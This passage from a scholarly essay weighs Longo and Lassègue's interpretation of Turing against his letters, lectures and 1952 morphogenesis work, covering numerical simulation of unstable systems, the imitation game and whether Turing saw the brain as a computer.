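Early in 1951, while waiting for Manchester's new Ferranti computer, Turing wrote in a letter that he hoped "chemical embryology" would be one of its first jobs. Philosophers at the Warsaw University of Technology quote this letter in *Turing's Biological Philosophy* (2023), but doubt that he ever ran his models on a computer. However, Turing says that he obtained the figures for the twenty-cell ring mainly with the Manchester computer. These figures include the final patterns, for which the linear equations no longer hold.

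Turing expected to depend on the machine even more in future. Most of an organism's development leads from one pattern to another, and he saw little hope of a general theory for that. A computer could handle only particular cases, but he thought this limitation was "probably of comparatively little importance". Dawes finds that Turing's later, unfinished work used non-linear equations and needed far more calculation, both by hand and by machine.

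Longo nevertheless argues that a computer simulating an unstable system produces only an imitation. In his 2002 reply to his commentators, he points out that the computer has to round its numbers at every step. In an unstable system, each rounding is a small disturbance that can eventually send the calculation along a very different path. The equations contain no such disturbances, so in his view the computer's path has causes that are absent from the equations. The famous pictures of chaotic systems on a screen resemble the real dynamics only in their general shape.

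Mathematicians have a partial answer, the shadowing lemma, which applies to some sufficiently regular unstable systems. If a computed path obeys the equations except for a small error at each step, the lemma guarantees that some exact path, starting from a slightly different place, stays close to the computed one throughout.

A point on a circle whose angle doubles at every step gives a simple case. The same doubling makes the logistic map unstable. We measure the angle in turns and ignore whole turns. Suppose a computer starts at 0.1, makes a rounding error that gives 0.201 instead of 0.2, and makes no more errors. The exact path from 0.1 soon diverges from the computed path, because the gap of 0.001 doubles at every step and reaches about half a turn nine steps later. But the exact path from 0.1005 also reaches 0.201 after one step, and it coincides with the computed path from then on.

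If the computer makes an error of at most ε at every step, one can adjust the starting point by half of the first error, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third and so on. The exact path from the adjusted starting point then always stays within ε of the computed one.

Longo replies that this guarantee is in the wrong direction. Every computed path has an exact path near it, but an exact path may have no computed path near it. He adds that in some systems, even a computed path may have no exact path near it.

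The doubling rule confirms his point about direction. Starting from one third of a turn, the exact path alternates forever between two thirds and one third. A binary computer can't store one third exactly. Each doubling shifts the stored digits one place left and discards any whole turn, so in the usual double-precision format the digits run out after 54 steps and the point stays at 0. Every other stored starting value also reaches 0 eventually, so no computed path can follow the exact one.

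Longo is therefore right that a computer can miss a particular path altogether. This often matters less to scientists who want to know how a system typically behaves, since they can learn much from a computed path that lies close to an exact one. Even then, the exact path may be atypical. For example, a point that stays at 0 obeys the doubling rule exactly, but almost no other path behaves like that.

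The objection has little force against Turing's simulation. Longo grants that digital calculations faithfully follow systems that are stable enough, and the ring settles into a stable pattern. Rounding errors might move the peaks around the ring, as molecular noise does, but they would hardly change their spacing.

The ring also weakens Longo's earlier complaint that a computer stops modelling a pendulum when a programmer adds random numbers. In Turing's calculation, the random disturbances represent real irregularities in the reactions. Without them, a ring whose cells all started with identical values would stay uniform, and the calculation would leave out part of what causes the pattern.

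Longo's term "imitation" thus covers two quite different programs, one that draws plausible answers from a list and one that calculates the consequences of proposed causes. The second may calculate them inaccurately, but a biologist can still use it to find out whether those causes would produce the pattern.

### Evidence from living things

Turing admitted that his biological examples were very limited, and he had no experiment showing that any organism used his mechanism. Longo and Lassègue mention that the Russian chemist Boris Belousov was observing pattern formation in a chemical reaction at about the same time. But Belousov's reaction is best known for oscillations and travelling waves, while the patterns that interested Turing most were stationary.

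*Turing's Biological Philosophy* describes the evidence since then as a partial confirmation. It cites work on chemical patterns, skin markings and seashells, and a study in which Raspopovic and colleagues argue that a mechanism of Turing's type is involved in the formation of fingers and toes.

A resemblance between a real pattern and a calculated one is weak evidence that reaction and diffusion produced the real one, since other mechanisms can make stripes and spots. The chemical wave-length allows a better test. If the reaction and diffusion rates stay the same while an animal grows, its stripes should keep their spacing and new ones should appear between them. If the animal had laid down its pattern once, the stripes would spread apart as the skin stretched.

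Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai reported in 1995 that as the marine angelfish *Pomacanthus* grows, new stripes appear between the old ones. This supports Turing's account of the spacing, but it doesn't identify the morphogens. To do that, biologists have to find the substances or cells that interact in the skin, alter them, and check whether the stripes change as the equations predict.

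## Whether Turing thought the brain is a computer

The claim that Turing thought the brain is a computer may mean that he thought the brain is a discrete-state machine, that a digital computer could simulate the brain as closely as anyone wished, or that a computer could converse as well as a person does. Longo's main point is that Turing did not think the brain is a discrete-state machine. Turing's 1950 sentence about the nervous system supports this reading, but it does not contradict the claims about simulation and conversation.

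If the brain were a discrete-state machine, a large enough digital computer could simulate it, and a computer that simulated a talking person's brain could also talk. Neither implication holds in reverse. A computer can calculate the position of a simple pendulum to a hundred decimal places although the pendulum moves continuously, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without simulating the grandmaster's brain. Someone who denies that the brain is a discrete-state machine can therefore still believe that a computer could simulate it, hold a conversation, or do both.

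Simulating a brain can also mean either tracking one particular brain, well enough to predict what its owner will say tomorrow, or only behaving as brains of that kind typically do. Longo's mathematical argument about growing errors is a serious objection to the first kind of simulation but a much weaker one to the second, as Turing showed with his ring of cells.

Longo accepts that Turing expected some success in conversation. In his letter to Turing, Longo calls the forecast for 2000 very modest compared with later promises of perfect humanoid robots. He is more doubtful about simulation, and tells Turing that in the 1950 article "you do not try at all" to understand how a human brain works or to model it mathematically. That is a fair description of the game, but Turing's letters show that he was very interested in modelling the brain.

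### From two cultures to three phases

In 2002 Longo placed Turing between two scientific cultures and said he pushed his machine as far as the mathematics of the day allowed. On this account, Turing had one consistent project and made an understandable mistake in it about unstable systems.

The letter and the 2020 article instead describe a development in which Turing first imagines himself as a machine (1936), then as a man, a woman and a machine (1950), and finally follows the growth of a biological form (1952). Longo and Lassègue compare this to Archimedes imagining himself as a body in water. Longo admits in the letter that he hesitated to read the 1950 article because he feared that Turing had merely repeated a simplification from the 1920s, when researchers who recorded neurons' electrical discharges treated a silent neuron as a 0 and a firing one as a 1. He was relieved to find that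 Turing wrote "exactly the opposite".

Longo and Lassègue claim that the 1950 article contradicts itself, and they defend this claim by comparing the article with the 1936 paper, in which Turing used only calculation to show that some things cannot be calculated. They argue that a reader who strictly follows the computational model of the mind will similarly discover something the model cannot account for. But in 1936 Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a certain procedure existed, and the 1950 article contains no such derivation.

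Longo and Lassègue then accuse later computationalists of misappropriating Turing's legacy. They name Stephen Wolfram, who develops a physics based on simple programs, and Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who has described life as "randomly evolving software". They object that both leave out measurement, which connects a mathematical description to the physical world. They also ask whether the constants of physics, such as the speed of light, are computable numbers in Turing's sense. No measurement could answer this, because a measurement gives only an interval, and every interval, however short, contains both computable and uncomputable numbers. This is a problem for anyone who claims to know that the universe is a computation, but it doesn't show that the universe isn't one.

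The charge of misappropriation needs more evidence than they give. In the passages they quote, Wolfram says we can "imagine a universe" that behaves like a Turing machine, and Chaitin openly proposes to ignore bodies and energy. Wolfram and Chaitin are making their own proposals, and neither attributes them to Turing in those passages.

### The reader and the interrogator

Longo and Lassègue support their reading of Turing's 1950 paper with an argument Lassègue has developed since the 1990s, that the conditions of the game defeat its stated aim of making the interrogator unable to tell the players apart. To be convinced, the reader has to identify with the interrogator. But to imagine the game at all, the reader must keep in mind that one player is a man and another a woman, or that one is a machine. The reader therefore has to be both able and unable to tell the players apart, and Longo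 and Lassègue conclude that the game points to something it cannot settle.

The contradiction is only apparent, because Turing tells the reader, but not the interrogator, who is who. The reader can know that X is a machine and still agree that nobody could have worked it out from the typed replies. Similarly, someone who reads about a drug trial knows that some patients took sugar pills, and can understand that the patients themselves couldn't tell.

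Longo and Lassègue also connect the game with Turing's homosexuality, which was then a crime in Britain. They see the concealment of the players' sex as a kind of camouflage, and as foreshadowing Turing's police interrogation in 1952. In the letter, Longo finds a meaning in Turing's sample sum, in which the player adds 34957 to 70764 and gets 105621 instead of 105721. He says the machine is imitating a woman, and women are supposed to be bad at mathematics. Turing gives a simpler explanation later in the article, which is that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away.

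A different explanation of the man and the woman in the game has better evidence. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, traces them to a lecture of June 1949 by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who worked at the same university as Turing. Jefferson said that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour, and that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". Turing marked his copy of the lecture in pencil and quoted it in his article. Gonçalves concludes that a game in which a man imitates a woman by typing was an ironic reply to Jefferson, since the man succeeds without her hormones. This doesn't exclude a private meaning, but Longo and Lassègue offer no document that shows one.

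Gonçalves considers the game a thought experiment. Turing presents it in four versions, in which a man imitates a woman, a machine imitates a woman, one machine imitates another, and a machine imitates a man. He leaves out details that a real experiment would need, such as the number of interrogators, and says he is asking about "imaginable computers", not those of 1950. Gonçalves compares this to the method of the physicist Ernst Mach, who would imagine a stone falling from greater and greater heights until it became natural to think of the moon as falling too. Turing's readers already accept that a man can pass for a woman on paper and that a computer can imitate another machine, and Turing invites them to extend the idea to a computer imitating a person.

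This is a convincing account of why the versions differ. Real trials are still worthwhile, because Turing also made a forecast that anyone can check, with a date, a five-minute limit and a percentage. But the account makes a hidden contradiction less likely, since on this reading Turing was patiently answering particular critics.

Lassègue's *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game* goes further and presents the 1950 article as unfinished work on the notion of form, not as the founding text of strong artificial intelligence, the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. But Turing's friend Gandy, quoted in the philosopher Jack Copeland's introduction to the article, recalled that Turing intended it "as propaganda", to persuade people that computers were capable of behaviour that must count as intelligent. Gandy's account fits the article, most of which answers objections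 to thinking machines and very little of which is about form.

### Mechanism and writing

In their 2012 paper, Longo and Lassègue discuss a parenthetical remark near the end of Turing's 1950 article: "Mechanism and writing are from our point of view almost synonymous." A discrete-state machine's table describes it completely, so its mechanism amounts to a set of written rules for turning some strings of signs into others. They give great weight to "almost". As they explain in 2020, mechanism and writing would be fully synonymous only if one could eliminate physical unpredictability, which affects every material system, including computers.

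The idea is sound, but Turing was making a different point. He had just compared a child's brain to a notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped that a child's brain had so little built into it that a programmer could easily imitate it and then educate the result. The remark in brackets explains why he could treat the brain's built-in mechanism as writing already in the notebook. It does not concern measurement or instability, and it supports a likeness between brains and written programs, where Longo and Lassègue need a difference.

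### Brains among the digital machines

Turing was writing about brains several years before the imitation game. In November 1946, while designing the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE) at the National Physical Laboratory in London, he wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wanted to build a machine that would adapt to its surroundings (Turing 1946). Turing advised him to run his experiments on the ACE instead, and said that he was less interested in practical computing than in "producing models of the action of the brain". Copeland (2004) prints much of the letter in *The Essential Turing*.

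Turing explains how the ACE could simulate a brain although it is built differently. A brain may work by growing new connections between its neurons. The ACE's wiring would stay the same, but its stored data could describe the connections and change as they grew. This explanation supports the view that a computer can simulate a brain, and doesn't require the brain to be discrete.

It also complicates Longo's distinction between imitations and models. Turing here uses "model" for a program that represents how the brain's connections change. Such a program is a hypothesis about causes, which makes it a model in Longo's sense too. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing uses both words for the same thing. He says that a universal machine can work as a "model" of any other machine, and that its operator first chooses which machine to "imitate". The contrast between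 the terms is useful, but it comes from Longo.

The 1947 lecture fits Longo's picture least well. Turing explains that the ACE has a clock, which allows its designers to treat time as a series of separate instants. He adds that all other digital computing machines known to him have one too, "except for human and other brains". He makes this remark in passing while discussing electronics, but the exception is hard to make sense of unless he counts brains as digital computing machines. He also estimates that the ACE's planned memory of about 200,000 binary digits is comparable with a minnow's.

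By 1948 Turing was more cautious. In a report called "Intelligent Machinery" he distinguished continuous from discrete machinery and wrote, as Gonçalves quotes him, that a brain "is probably" continuous but "is very similar to much discrete machinery". The report supports Longo on the strict classification of the brain as continuous. But Turing adds that brains are very nearly discrete, and that nature could have made them fully discrete without changing any of their essential properties. If so, the brain's continuity has little to do with its intelligence. Longo holds nearly the opposite view, that continuity and instability separate a brain from any computer.

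Copeland calls Turing a leading early exponent of the theory that the human brain is "in effect a digital computer". The 1947 lecture directly supports this claim. The 1950 sentence about the nervous system counts against it, unless "in effect" means that the difference doesn't affect what a brain can do. In that case, the 1948 report also supports it.

The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022) compares the same three texts and finds that Turing ended up between the two usual positions. In 1950 he compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, but he did not call it an analog computer, as such machines are now known. The essay suggests that he may have been considering a third possibility, that the brain computes in its own way. Its author believes that it does. A neuron either fires or does not, as in a digital device, but neurons carry information mostly through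 their firing rate, which varies continuously.

This possibility matters for Longo's argument because a brain that isn't a discrete-state machine could still be a computer, just as an analog computer is. However, the essay's suggestion about Turing is tentative, and Turing never described such a third kind of computation.

The same essay gives Longo some support on who first called the brain a digital computer. In a 1943 paper, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts argued that neurons are equivalent to logic gates, devices that turn a few binary inputs into one binary output. McCulloch later described the paper as treating brains as Turing machines. Credit for the idea should therefore go to McCulloch and Pitts, who drew on Turing's mathematics but made the claim about brains on their own.

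### What a computer could calculate about a brain

Turing gave his fullest public argument for simulation in May 1951, in the BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. He argued that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine if someone programs it to work out what that machine would do. If real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

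He then listed the assumptions a critic might reasonably challenge. The computer would need enough speed and storage, probably at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester machine. The brain's behaviour would also have to be "in principle predictable by calculation". Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do such a calculation, and noted that the astronomer Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made it impossible even in theory.

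The talk clearly favours the simulation reading, though as a conditional claim. Turing mentions quantum uncertainty as an obstacle to prediction, but not the growth of small errors, which he had described a year earlier using the example of the electron and the avalanche. Longo's mathematics would be most useful in addressing this omission. If small errors grow this way in brains, nobody could measure a brain accurately enough to predict it for long, even if quantum mechanics presented no difficulty.

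Turing had an answer to this in a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves publishes. If we can describe a neuron by probabilities, he writes, a larger and faster version of the Manchester computer could in principle calculate the behaviour of any mechanism made of such neurons. He then corrects himself to say the computer could "calculate random samples of its behaviour".

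Suppose a neuron receiving a certain input fires seven times out of ten. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the simulated neuron fire if the number is below 0.7. It then passes the result to the connected neurons and repeats the procedure for each of them. The outcome is one possible behavior of such a network, and another run will give a different one. The computer does not predict what any actual brain will do, so it doesn't need an exact measurement of one.

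This resembles Turing's random answers for π, but here the probabilities apply to the parts of the system instead of its final answers. So the program contains a theory of how the behaviour arises, and that theory could be wrong about neurons. Longo could still object that the probabilities might depend on quantities too fine to measure or store. Turing's claim holds only "so long as" such a description covers what we know about neurons, and he offers no evidence that it covers enough.

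In the same letter, Turing calls the difference between brains and machines "largely a quantitative matter", but thinks we may never have enough storage or find the right program. He adds, "Naturally one won't make a man that way ever", and says the result would be "another species of the thinking genus". This is hard to reconcile with Gonçalves's earlier interpretation, in *Machines will think* (2020), that Turing believed in a mechanical "mindbrain" and intended to build a digital replica of it, since a different species would not be a replica. In his later paper, Gonçalves himself describes the relation between brains and machines as one of analogy, not identity.

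### The embryo and the brain

In the three-phase story, Turing moved on from thinking machines to embryos. Longo and Lassègue write that in 1952 he completely set aside his earlier experience, including the discrete-state machine. The dates make this doubtful, because Turing (1951) described his theory of embryos to the biologist J. Z. Young on 8 February, three months before he told BBC listeners that computers could reasonably be called brains.

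When Young asked about the brain, Turing replied that he wasn't working on it at present because embryology was "yielding more easily to treatment". He thought the two subjects were "not altogether unconnected", since an embryo has to be able to grow a brain, and his theory might show how this limits the brain's structure. Young had also told him that neurons grow when stimulated, which Turing thought might allow them to "form a particular circuit, rather than to reach a particular place".

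The letter is evidence of continuity between the two projects. It gives Longo some support, since Turing treats the brain as a living thing that has to grow and expects the continuous chemistry of the embryo to help explain the brain's structure. But the structure he hopes to explain is the circuits that neurons form, and nothing in the letter suggests that a computer couldn't simulate the result.

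*Turing's Biological Philosophy* reaches a similar conclusion about the theory of embryos. The theory's mathematics of continuous change is quite unlike the mathematics of computability, but Turing wanted a version that computers could work with. He also described how the chemicals interact without identifying them. The study compares this to his treatment of computation, where the same procedure can run on physically different machines. It nevertheless argues that he could look for mechanical explanations without believing that nature as a whole is a machine. Longo could accept this, but it doesn't imply that Turing had given up on computers.

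In June 1953, a year before his death, Turing declined an invitation from the American mathematician Claude Shannon to contribute to a book on automata, explaining that he had spent two years on the mathematics of morphogenesis. According to Gonçalves, he added that he expected "to get back to cybernetics very shortly".
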